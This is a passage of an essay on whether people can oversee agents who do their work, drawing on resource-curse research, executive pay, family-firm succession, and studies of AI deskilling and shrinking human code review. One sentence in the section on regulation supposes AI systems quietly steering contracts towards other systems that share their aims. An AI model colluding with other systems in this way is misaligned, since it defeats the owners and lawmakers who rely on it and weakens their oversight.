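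How oil producers' growth compares with other countries' depends heavily on the years chosen. Stevens (2015) notes in *The Resource Curse Revisited* that oil producers were in trouble for much of that period, partly because prices fell sharply in the 1980s. Between 1990 and 2006, when prices were mostly rising, oil producers' economies grew about 40 percent faster than the rest of the world. Resource-rich countries also seem to have grown faster than others before the 1970s.

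Resource wealth is usually measured as a share of the economy, which creates another problem. Suppose two countries each export £1 billion of oil a year, and the rest of the economy produces £1 billion in one and £9 billion in the other. Oil makes up half of the first economy and a tenth of the second. If researchers find that countries with a high oil share are poor, the reason may only be that poor countries produce little else. Chirkova distinguishes *dependence* on resources, which this share measures, from *abundance*. Norway has plenty of oil, but at the time of her data, profits from natural resources were only about 9 percent of its output.

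Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2016), in *Natural Resources and Economic Growth*, combined 605 estimates from 43 studies to test the "resource curse", the idea that natural resources harm economic growth. About 40 percent of the research had found that resources harm growth, 40 percent had found no effect, and 20 percent had found a benefit. This count could mislead because journals may prefer to publish striking results. After allowing for this and for differences in method, Havranek and colleagues concluded that overall support for the curse was weak.

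The studies disagreed partly because only some took account of the quality of a country's institutions, such as its courts and civil service. Chirkova writes that recent authors almost unanimously see a danger for countries with weak institutions, even if there is no clear effect on average. This fits Norway well. But if oil money itself corrupts courts and officials, a study that compares only countries with equally good institutions will miss part of the damage. The average effect on growth is probably small, but there could still be serious harm in some countries and large benefits in others.

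### Oil and democracy

The political version of the claim bears more directly on who controls the state. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, described the *rentier state*, which receives large payments from foreigners for its resources. He observed that such a government does not need to tax its people and can afford to bribe or repress its opponents. Later writers reversed the slogan of the American Revolution to "no representation without taxation". Smith and Waldner trace the history of the rentier state idea in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*.

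Michael Ross published the theory's best-known statistical test in 2001 and found that oil-exporting states tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that comparing countries with one another confuses the effect of oil with everything else that makes Saudi Arabia different from Sweden. They compared each country with itself over time, as Smith and Forster did with sugar estates, but over a much longer period that often began before the country had oil. They found no general tendency for rising oil income to make a country more autocratic.

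Smith and Waldner, who review several decades of this research in their book, think the curse is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Elsewhere the record is mixed. Oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and the long-standing dictatorships of Indonesia and Mexico both lost power at the end of the twentieth century despite their oil. Smith and Waldner also find signs that oil has helped some new democracies last.

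Smith and Waldner also doubt that the Gulf monarchies are evidence that oil prevents democracy. Small states such as Kuwait and Qatar might not have survived as separate countries without oil and the foreign protection it attracted. Larger neighbours absorbed other small principalities, so nobody can observe how those would have been governed had they survived. A sample that contains only the survivors will include many tiny, oil-rich monarchies even if oil never stopped a country from becoming democratic. When they correct for this, they no longer find evidence of a political curse.

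Their conclusion is a minority view, since most published studies still support some version of the curse. But many of those studies used measures and methods that later researchers have rejected. The safest reading is that oil can help an existing autocracy survive, at least in some places and periods, and that there is much less reason to think it destroys a working democracy.

### The intelligence curse

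Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the theory to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can affect who holds power, by voting or by revolt. A government that wants more tax revenue builds schools and roads because educated people with good transport earn more. If AI does the work, the government can live on taxes from AI companies, as an oil state lives on oil, and spending on schools no longer raises its revenue. Drago and Laine therefore expect powerful institutions to stop investing in people, who will then be unable to support themselves.

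They expect this curse to be worse than the one from oil. An oil state knows that its wells may run dry, so it has some reason to develop other industries, but AI will not run out. An oil state also needs people to handle the oil and to serve as soldiers and clerks, but AI and robots could replace them.

Drago and Laine acknowledge that some oil states treat their citizens well, and cite a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that the rulers faced, since a ruler who fears a revolt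 has more reason to spend the money on winning popular support.

Drago and Laine conclude from such cases that a country can escape the curse in two ways. It can have strong democratic institutions before the money arrives, as Norway did, or it can develop an economy that needs its people. They reject the Omani route for AI states because, like Borretti, they expect AI to leave rulers with little to fear from a revolt, and because a ruler who had bought off his people could always return to repression.

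The oil evidence only partly supports this argument, because it does not show that states with resource income usually neglect their people. Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its state revenue from oil, on Drago and Laine's figures, yet it has paid for schools, hospitals and millions of salaries. Revenue alone would also be a poor warning sign of the intelligence curse. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse is taking hold when other countries' revenues look like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but these three have treated their citizens very differently. Congo is also a weak example of a state funded by its minerals. Drago and Laine begin with its $24 trillion of minerals, but these are still in the ground and have earned no income, and the country has suffered decades of war and dictatorship.

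The evidence does support the conditional part of the intelligence curse argument, that citizens do badly when they can neither vote a government out nor frighten it. The argument then depends mostly on whether AI would take away those powers, which is a claim about leverage and weapons. Studies of oil cannot test that claim, because every oil state has needed people to guard its ruler and staff its offices, even if some of them had to come from abroad.

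Some papers on AI leave out this dispute. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a conference paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, presents the resource curse as an established fact and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman "live in abject poverty". This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, and Oman is the success story in the comparison that Drago and Laine quote. The error makes the danger look better documented than it is, but it does not refute the case for the tax, which also rests on the loss of revenue from wages.

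The Saudi case points to a more modest worry, that a state can keep supporting its people generously while they have no say in how it earns the money and few ways to find out. Norwegians kept both a say and the means to find out, helped by a parliament older than the oil industry, a civil service that learned the business and a press that covered it. But they also kept their jobs, and no oil democracy has yet shown whether voters would keep reading the accounts after most of them had stopped working.

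## Heirs and passive shareholders

Shareholders in large companies already receive income from work they neither do nor watch, and many never open the company's accounts. They and the heirs of family firms are easier to study than planters or oil states, because thousands of companies report their profits every year and can be compared. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means observed that the owners of a modern corporation no longer control it, according to Dissent's *The Corporation in America*. Stockholders are effectively passive, and their only real power is to sell their shares.

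Selling protects an owner less than dismissing the manager would. A shareholder who sells because the managers waste money leaves them in charge, and if other investors have noticed the waste, the share price has already fallen. A small shareholder has little reason to do more than sell. Suppose the managers of a company worth £10 billion waste £100 million. Someone with £1,000 of its shares loses £10, too little to pay for an hour of an accountant's time. An investor with 5 percent of the company loses £5 million and can afford a team of accountants.

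Some historians doubt that ownership was ever as scattered as Berle and Means believed. Cheffins and Bank review this work in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (2009). They accept that American companies have varied widely, but still consider the separation of ownership from control the right starting point.

### Paying managers for luck

Managers' pay can show the effects of weak owners. In theory, owners should reward a chief executive for good decisions and ignore observable luck, because paying for luck makes the executive's income riskier without giving any reason to work harder. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested this in 2001, partly on the 51 largest American oil companies between 1977 and 1994. *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?* (Davis and Hausman, 2018) describes their method and repeats it with newer data.

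The basic equation is

log(pay) = α + β × log(company value),

where β is roughly the percentage by which pay rises when the company's value rises by 1 percent. On its own, this mixes skill with luck, since a company may be worth more because its chief executive found a new field or because oil became dearer. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore first estimated how much of each change in value the oil price could explain, and then related pay to that part alone. No chief executive of an American oil company sets the world oil price, so this part contains luck and no skill. If boards ignored luck, β would be close to zero.

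Bertrand and Mullainathan found a β of 0.38 for changes in value of all kinds and 0.35 for changes caused by the oil price, so chief executives apparently gained almost as much from luck as from anything else. But the oil price estimate was very imprecise, with a 95 percent range from about 0.02 to 0.68.

Davis and Hausman studied the five best-paid executives at each of 78 companies from 1992 to 2016. They found a β of 0.29 for all changes in company value and 0.19 for changes due to oil prices, the latter with a much narrower range of about 0.09 to 0.29. At 0.19, a chief executive paid $8 million, the average in the last decade of their data, would gain about $150,000 when higher oil prices raised the company's value by 10 percent. Oil prices had no such effect on pay in manufacturing or services, which makes it less likely that a general boom explains the result. But every company faced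 the same oil price, so the test relies on a single series of price changes.

Some of this pay may be in the owners' interest. When oil prices are high, companies expand and may need more from their executives. After Davis and Hausman controlled for each firm's workforce and investment, the oil effect fell from 0.19 to 0.13. LSE Business Review also suggests that a firm expecting high profits has more to lose if its chief executive leaves. This is less convincing for oil companies, which recruit few chief executives from outside the industry. Davis and Hausman conclude that they cannot tell from their data how much of the effect is agency rent.

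They also found that pay rose more when oil prices went up than it fell when they came down. This pattern may not be real, though many researchers have treated it as a sign that managers control their own pay. Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, point out that testing for it requires at least 17 choices, such as which companies count as rivals. They used industry and market returns to measure luck and ran more than 200 versions of the test on American companies from 1992 to 2014. Bad luck lowered pay significantly less than good luck raised it in fewer than 3 percent of the results from their alternative starting points, which is no more than chance would produce. They found no such pattern in any single industry either. Managers may still receive too much for good luck, but the evidence that they are protected from bad luck is weak.

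Having a large shareholder seems to restrain executive pay. *Executive Compensation as an Agency Problem* (Bebchuk and Fried, 2003) reports Bertrand and Mullainathan's finding that chief executives tended to receive more pay for luck where no outside shareholder held at least 5 percent. It also cites a study in which doubling the largest outside shareholder's stake was associated with 12 to 14 percent lower non-salary pay. These are correlations, and large investors may prefer companies that are already well run. But they fit the sums above, since only someone with a large stake gains much by objecting.

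Small shareholders who overpay chief executives for luck can look up the oil price as easily as anyone else. Their main difficulty is agreeing to act on it. A better contract may not help if nobody enforces it. In Britain, many companies adopted contracts that pay the chief executive only for beating similar firms. Bell, Pedemonte and Van Reenen (2021) found in *CEO pay and the rise of relative performance contracts* that pay still rose with luck. They explain that in weakly governed firms, a chief executive who missed the targets could get a more generous award the next time.

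### When an heir becomes chief executive

An heir with a controlling stake has no trouble getting other owners to agree, but may use that control to take a job that somebody else would do better. In *Inherited Control and Firm Performance* (2006), the economist Francisco Pérez-González examined 335 changes of chief executive at American public companies. In 122 of them, the new chief was related by blood or marriage to the old one, to the founder or to a large shareholder. The relatives were on average eight years younger than the other new chiefs when they took over.

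He measured each firm's operating profit as a percentage of its assets, averaged over the three years before and the three years after the change. Profitability fell by 1.88 percentage points under relatives and rose by 0.21 points under others. The 2.09-point gap was about 15 percent of what the firms had been earning.

This method compares each firm with itself, as Smith and Forster did with sugar estates. Subtracting the change at firms with unrelated successors removes whatever usually follows a new appointment. Very profitable firms also tend to fall back towards the average, whoever runs them, so Pérez-González compared each firm with others in its industry that had recently done equally well. The gap was still about two points.

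He then divided the relatives by education. Profitability did not change under the 68 who had attended one of 189 selective American colleges. It fell by 4.31 points under the other 54, a few of whom had studied abroad or at a college he could not identify. Profitability did not fall under unrelated chief executives from less selective colleges, so the colleges themselves do not explain the drop. Those managers had already proved themselves at work, which an heir did not have to do to get the job.

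The study covers only firms founded before 1971 that had survived to 1994. A more serious limit is that families choose when to appoint an heir. If they tend to do so just as a firm's best years are ending, the heir will appear to have caused a decline that would have happened anyway.

Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006), in *Inside the Family Firm*, got around this problem by using the sex of the departing chief executive's first child. They linked company records to Denmark's population register for 5,334 successions between 1994 and 2002, a third of which stayed in the family. A relative took over in 39 percent of cases where the first child was a boy and 29.4 percent where it was a girl. Before the succession, the two groups of firms were similar in size, age and profits, and the families had similar numbers of children and divorces. The first child's sex was a matter of chance,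 much like the deaths of planters that left some St Vincent estates to an agent.

After the succession, profitability at the firms with a first-born boy fell by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points relative to the others. But a boy changed the choice of successor in only about one case in ten, so those few firms must account for the whole difference. Taking the lower figure, the effect of a family successor is therefore

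0.8 / 0.096 ≈ 8 percentage points.

Other versions of the estimate were smaller, and Bennedsen and colleagues summarise the loss as at least four percentage points. A separate test, based on chief executives who died in the year of the change, gave 3.7. The average firm earned 6.5 percent on its assets, so a loss of eight points would have wiped out its profit. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A simple comparison of family and other successions gives a loss of about 1.4 points, but Bennedsen and colleagues suggest that this figure is too low because families appoint a relative when they expect the firm to do well and an outsider when they expect trouble.

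Their method measures the effect only at firms where the child's sex affected the choice of successor. It leaves out heirs so able that their families would have chosen them whether they were daughters or sons. Most of the firms were also small, and those that passed to a relative had average assets of about $1.4 million. In industries where family succession was common, the estimated loss was smaller and could have been zero. The loss was clearest in fast-growing industries and those with highly educated workers, where a manager has more opportunities to make mistakes.

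### Heirs who hire someone else

An heir who runs a firm badly is failing at the agent's job, which is managing. People who lived off AI would need to be good at choosing and judging a manager, and an heir might be good at that without being able to run a firm. The Danish records allow a partial test. Bennedsen and colleagues looked separately at firms where a member of the departing chief's family stayed on the board. In those firms, the loss under a family chief was almost the same, so families who kept a board seat but handed the management to an outsider did better than those who kept both the seat and the management.

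This is encouraging for owners who delegate, but it does not show that idle heirs choose well. The relative on the board may often have been the retired chief executive, who had decades of experience in the business. Bennedsen and colleagues also lacked detailed ownership records. Pérez-González cites a study by Belén Villalonga and Raphael Amit that found founding families raised a company's value only while the founder was still an executive or director. So the evidence that heirs should give up management is stronger than the evidence that they add anything as owners.

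Whether heirs can direct a firm through hired managers also depends on why they manage badly themselves. Warren Buffett, the investor, compared picking a chief executive from the family to picking an Olympic team from the eldest sons of past gold medallists. If the only problem is that a family has few candidates, an heir can hire from outside. But Pérez-González notes that his results are also consistent with the "Carnegie conjecture", the idea that great wealth weakens the will to work. An heir who has never had to work might choose managers as carelessly as he would have run the firm. The study's results cannot be used to determine which explanation is correct.

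Very rich families often employ a *family office*, a private firm that manages one family's money. A family office can hire professionals and replace an outside fund manager who does badly, but somebody in the family must still judge the office. Few family offices publish their results, so a comparison like the Danish one would be hard to make.

Ordinary savers are more likely to own shares through an index fund, which buys every company on a list. The fund can't punish bad managers by selling, because it has to hold whatever is on the list. But it can vote, and it combines thousands of small stakes into one large enough to matter. Bebchuk and Fried describe research on institutional investors in general. In a study of almost 2,000 firms between 1991 and 1997, executives earned less where institutions held more concentrated stakes. But another study, of the 200 largest American companies,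 found that pay was lower only where a company's big investors had no other business with it. Pay was higher where they did, for example by managing the company's pension fund. A saver who chose a fund by its fees and past returns would not learn whether it had such business with the companies it held.

### What money can buy

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell expects the ability to buy good management to matter more once machines can do all work. He starts from Thomas Piketty's finding that larger American university endowments earned higher returns between 1980 and 2010. Piketty attributes this to big funds' ability to hire better managers and their wider choice of investments. Endowments are useful evidence about owners who delegate, because their trustees choose managers on behalf of an active university rather than running companies themselves. But the figures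 do not separate the effect of the managers' skill from that of the wider choice, and large funds may also have taken more risk.

Part of the advantage comes from spreading a cost. If advice costs C a year and raises an owner's return by a proportion *b*, it is worth buying when the owner's wealth W satisfies

*b* × W > C.

If good advice costs £50,000 a year and adds 1 percent a year to an owner's wealth, only people with more than £5 million gain by buying it. If an AI adviser could do the same for £50, a saver with £5,000 would break even. Trammell expects that, eventually, everyone who spends the same amount on AI advice will get equally good advice. Knowing the right people would then no longer be an advantage, but having a bigger budget still would. An owner who spends a thousandth of their wealth on advice would spend £100,000 if they had £100 million, and £10 if they had £10,000.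 How much this matters depends on what the extra £99,990 buys, which nobody knows yet. If the cheap adviser is almost as good, small owners will be better off than they are now.

Good advice also does little for investors who can't buy what it recommends. Privately held firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent at the time of Trammell's essay. Some of the fastest growth happens in young private firms. Their value often lies in secret technology, which only large investors can pay experts to examine. Trammell adds that if a few people ended up with nearly all wealth, few companies would bother to sell shares to everyone else.

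This would deprive small owners of profits and also of a way to check their agents. A Norwegian politician can compare the oil fund's return with an index because the companies in the fund have public prices. If a saver's adviser had bought stakes in private firms, there would be no public prices to use, and the saver might have to accept the adviser's own estimate of what the stakes were worth.

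Pooling money could help. If 100,000 people each put £10,000 into a fund, it would have £1 billion and could hire the same advisers as a billionaire. Trammell suggests making this easier, for example by letting banks invest deposits more freely. The members would still need to judge the people or systems running the fund. Nauru's phosphate trust could afford good advisers, but it lost tens of millions because of one bad adviser.

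Many people would have little to pool. By Trammell's figures, the richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of the public shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1 percent. Mistakes would also become permanent. If an heir wastes a fortune today, the heir or the heir's children can earn a living, but in a fully automated economy the family could not expect wages to restore its position. Trammell therefore expects rich families to make more use of trusts that stop descendants from spending the capital, as English landowners did with strict settlements. Such a trust keeps an heir from overspending but does not make the heir any better at judging the trustee.

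Trammell assumes that AI advisers will serve whoever pays them. One reader of the essay objects, citing Beren Millidge's argument that AI managers will know far more than owners. The reader predicts that the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero.

### Borrowed competence

Most small shareholders could not detect fraud in a company's accounts, yet many have earned good returns for decades because other people do the checking. Companies must by law publish their figures, auditors test them, and courts can punish managers who lie. Professional investors study the results and trade on them, so the price a small saver pays already reflects much of what those investors know. In the audit calculation, the combined chance that someone watching the company will spot a cheat is high, even though the saver's own chance may be close to zero.

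Families in Denmark probably relied on similar help when they handed a firm to an outsider. Danish law required external accountants to approve annual reports, and Denmark scored ten out of ten on a well-known measure of the rule of law. Bennedsen and colleagues suggest that strong legal protection may make it safer to hire an outsider. Where courts are weak, a family may be right to choose a mediocre son over a brilliant manager who could steal the business.

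Bebchuk and Fried describe gaps in each of these protections at American companies. Directors are supposed to supervise the chief executive on the shareholders' behalf, but they usually get their seats through a list of candidates drawn up by management, which is normally the only list. In 2001, directors of the 200 largest companies received an average of $152,626 each, and few would want to risk losing that by disputing the chief executive's pay. Consultants who advise on pay also have reasons to please the executives. Company law effectively keeps courts from reviewing pay.

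A takeover can remove bad managers even when the directors will not. An investor buys the company, replaces the managers and profits when its value recovers. But in the late 1990s, a buyer whom the managers opposed had to pay on average 40 percent more than the market price. At that premium, the buyer of a badly run company with a market value of £100 million would have to make it worth more than £140 million to profit. The managers could therefore waste up to £40 million, more than a quarter of what the company could be worth, before a takeover became profitable.

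Publicity sometimes works where these methods fail. Bebchuk and Fried cite research from the 1990s which found that companies facing shareholder resolutions against their executives' pay cut the chief executive's pay by an average of $2.7 million over the next two years. Chief executives whose pay drew bad press later received relatively small rises. Managers respond by taking pay in forms that outsiders are less likely to notice, which Bebchuk and Fried call "camouflage". Publishing a figure in a footnote may be enough for professional investors, but it won't embarrass managers unless the public understands it.

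All this checking is paid work, so an economy in which AI did most productive work would probably automate it too. AI auditors might be better than human ones. They could read every invoice instead of a sample, and a regulator could check them the way the researchers in Gujarat checked human auditors. But if the company, its auditor and the second checker all used copies of one AI model, their agreement would prove little.

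Regulation could less easily replace active investors. Savers in index funds can rely on market prices because other investors try to profit by finding mispriced companies. Competing AI systems could do this as long as different owners paid them to look for different things. If most people put their money in the same fund, or asked the same model for advice, prices would reflect fewer independent judgements.

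Somebody would also have to keep the rules up to date. A law that makes companies report salaries is of little use once managers take their gains in another form, and AI systems may gain in ways no present law covers, such as steering contracts towards other systems that share their aims. Lawmakers have so far learned about new tricks from accountants, journalists, rival firms and angry investors. If only AI systems understood the companies, lawmakers would have to ask AI systems what companies should disclose. They would then need a reason to trust the answer that was independent of those systems.

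## What people lose when AI does the work

Auditors and professional investors can protect small shareholders because they learned to judge companies by working with accounts. If AI did that work, fewer people would get the practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the same problem in automated industrial plants. A designer who distrusts human operators automates as much as possible, which leaves the operators to do the tasks that proved too hard to automate and to take over when the machine fails. Controlling a failing process usually takes more skill than controlling a normal one, but operators who have spent months watching the process run have had no practice in controlling it. Physical skills fade without use, and Bainbridge argues that the knowledge needed to deal with an unfamiliar fault develops only when people use it and see whether it works.

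Watching is hard too. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display closely for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can copy figures without taking them in. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, Bainbridge says its operators have "an impossible task", because they have no good way of telling which decisions to reject.

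One way to keep operators in practice is to let them run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. Another is to train them on a simulator, though it can only simulate faults that someone has thought of. The more reliable the automation, the less practice operators get on the job, so the best automated plants may have to spend the most on training.

### Finding growths without the AI

The best-known recent test comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removing them. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres switched it on or off depending on the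 date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the following three months, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The 95 percent confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5.

These doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how in three months. They also still did almost half of their examinations without AI, far more practice than Bainbridge's short period in each shift. If AI caused the fall, it probably did so by making them look less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to help become less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when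 AI was on.

A change in the mix of patients may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. That would help explain why the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients with the AI on, compared with 28.4 percent before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because they compare it with doctors whom AI has already made less careful. After they adjusted for the patients' age and sex, however, the difference between 25.3 and 28.4 percent could have been due to chance.

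Much of the fall also came from a few people. The detection rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men, and the men's drop could be chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which would also happen if those centres had been lucky at first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

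A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 percent of patients before they used AI and in 27.2 percent after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors did so in 31.9 percent of patients before AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, only the rise during AI use was statistically significant.

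Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors work alone again. That would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost skill. But their trial could easily have missed a real decline. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The beginners were also well over a year further into the study by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden any harm.

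*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors' unaided work suffers after they use AI, the Polish one. The claim that AI is already making experienced doctors worse therefore depends on a single before-and-after comparison.

### Never learning the skill

Beginners who rely on AI from the start may never learn a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

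The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper itself reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group did not finish significantly sooner, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest in debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. Debugging is also one of the skills people would need most if their job were to check AI-written code.

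How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Four programmers had it write everything. They finished fastest, in about 20 minutes, and scored 39 percent. Seven asked it only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. Two let it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked more questions may have been more curious to begin with. But the results suggest that people who want to learn can still do so while using AI.

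The experiment took about an hour, and Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible. Participants took the quiz straight afterwards, so it does not show what either group remembered a month later. The assistant used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and responded only when prompted. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents that carry out a whole task on their own. In two early pilots, between a quarter and about a third of the programmers told not to use AI used it anyway. Employers who want trainees to practise unaided may have the same difficulty.

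Other beginners seem to have learned more with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had learned colonoscopy with an AI system to doctors who had trained conventionally. The AI-trained doctors scored better on quality measures in their later examinations. The study included only six doctors and did not assign them randomly, so differences in talent could explain the result. Still, it makes sense that the two kinds of AI would have different effects, because a system that puts a box around a growth shows trainees what to look for and leaves the rest of the examination to them, while an assistant that writes the whole program does the exercise for the learner.

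When newcomers never learn a skill, the effect takes longer to show than when experienced people lose it. Bainbridge noticed that former manual operators were supervising the first automated plants with skills that later generations could not be expected to have. Suppose people in a profession work for 40 years, and their ages are evenly spread. If nobody new learned the skill, half of those who had it would have retired within 20 years, even if none of them forgot anything. For much of that time, supervision would appear to work well.

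The supply of future programmers may already be shrinking in the United States. Business Standard reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) that undergraduate numbers in computer and information science fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Graduate programmes lost 27 percent of their students in two years. News reports attribute the decline to AI and the loss of junior programming jobs, mainly on the basis of timing. But graduate programmes depend heavily on foreign students, whose numbers can fall for other reasons. The subject had also been growing fast, so some of the missing students may have been more interested in a good salary than in understanding software.

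### More code than people can check

Experienced people can also lose track of the work because there is too much of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target for each engineer to complete twice as many pull requests within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes to the code that a colleague normally reviews. The company roughly reached the target in ten months, by which time AI was writing about 90 percent of the changes.

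The company had 3.1 times as many changes as before, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. People reviewed 68 percent of changes, down from 89 percent, and left written comments on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. AI reviewers covered 84 percent of changes, up from about 19 percent.

Suppose the company had been making 100 changes a month. About 11 would have had no human review, and 39 would have had a written comment. At the later rates, it would make 310 changes, about 99 with no human review and 65 with a comment. People were therefore commenting on more changes, but the number that no person reviewed had grown about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the period. Most of the additional reviews were approvals without a comment.

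This did no obvious damage. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, and soon after merging an AI-written change, they were no more likely to fix bugs than to add new features. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers did it well enough. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. Reviewing also teaches people how the software works, and a reviewer who approves a change without a comment has probably learned little from it. The study covered one enthusiastic company with no limit on its spending on AI tools, so other companies may not have changed as much.

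Public code shows a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests to open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. By the end of the period, 17 percent contained traces of AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without such traces, but the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a small number of prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", evidently developers who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30 percent.

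### Asking authors to explain their work

Universities and conferences have relied on a finished paper as evidence that its authors understood the subject. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (2026), the computer scientist Uriel Feige writes that this evidence is becoming weaker in theoretical computer science. He reports that work done almost entirely by AI, and good enough for a major conference, is becoming more common.

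The organisers of STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, responded with experimental rules for 2027, described in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). Each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work, and nobody may submit more than five papers. STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665.

A video is easy to make and quick to watch, but an author could rehearse a script that AI wrote. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake, though the questioner would have to understand the paper. Either test may also become a formality. Examinations did not keep Manchu in use among the Qing bannermen, and authors may likewise learn enough about their paper to make the video and then never need that knowledge again.

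For its 2027 conference, ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, limits each author to 20 submissions, or one if they have never published at a major conference in the field. The limits protect reviewers' time but don't test whether anyone understands the papers, although a newcomer who can submit only one has more reason to learn it well.

### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) partly tests whether people can keep the decisions about what to do and leave only the labour to AI. On eight AI research tasks, a person or a model decided which experiments to run. A separate AI system, which was not told whether its instructions came from a human, wrote the code and reported the results. Each participant had 40 hours of computing time on a single chip. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt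 on each task among 24 human experts. The 95 percent range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even its lower end is above the human level. The comparison favours models in one respect, because only experiments counted towards the computing limit and models could reason without limit within five days.

An owner who could not have designed any of these experiments could still tell who did best, because participants were scored on a test set they could not see. Many decisions can't be scored this way. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and counted the considered preference of experienced researchers as the right answer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them on 60 percent of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. The paper estimates that human researchers would agree 77 percent of the time. This shows that the model's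 judgement often differed from the experts', but not that it was worse, because a model that rejected a proposal over a flaw the experts had all missed would be marked wrong.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar divide in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Choosing questions may therefore remain a human strength for a while, though that strength could disappear quickly. Hall and Myers cite *TasteVal*, which found that models' ability to choose experiments had doubled every three months since December 2025.

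AI may take over the checking too. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper that compared AI reviews of unpublished research with reviews by well-paid experts. Former journal editors who did not know which reviews were AI-written preferred those reviews in a large majority of cases. A review can impress an editor and still miss an error, so this is weaker evidence than a count of the errors each reviewer found. Still, it is a reason to doubt that people will always be the better critics.

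### The skills an owner needs

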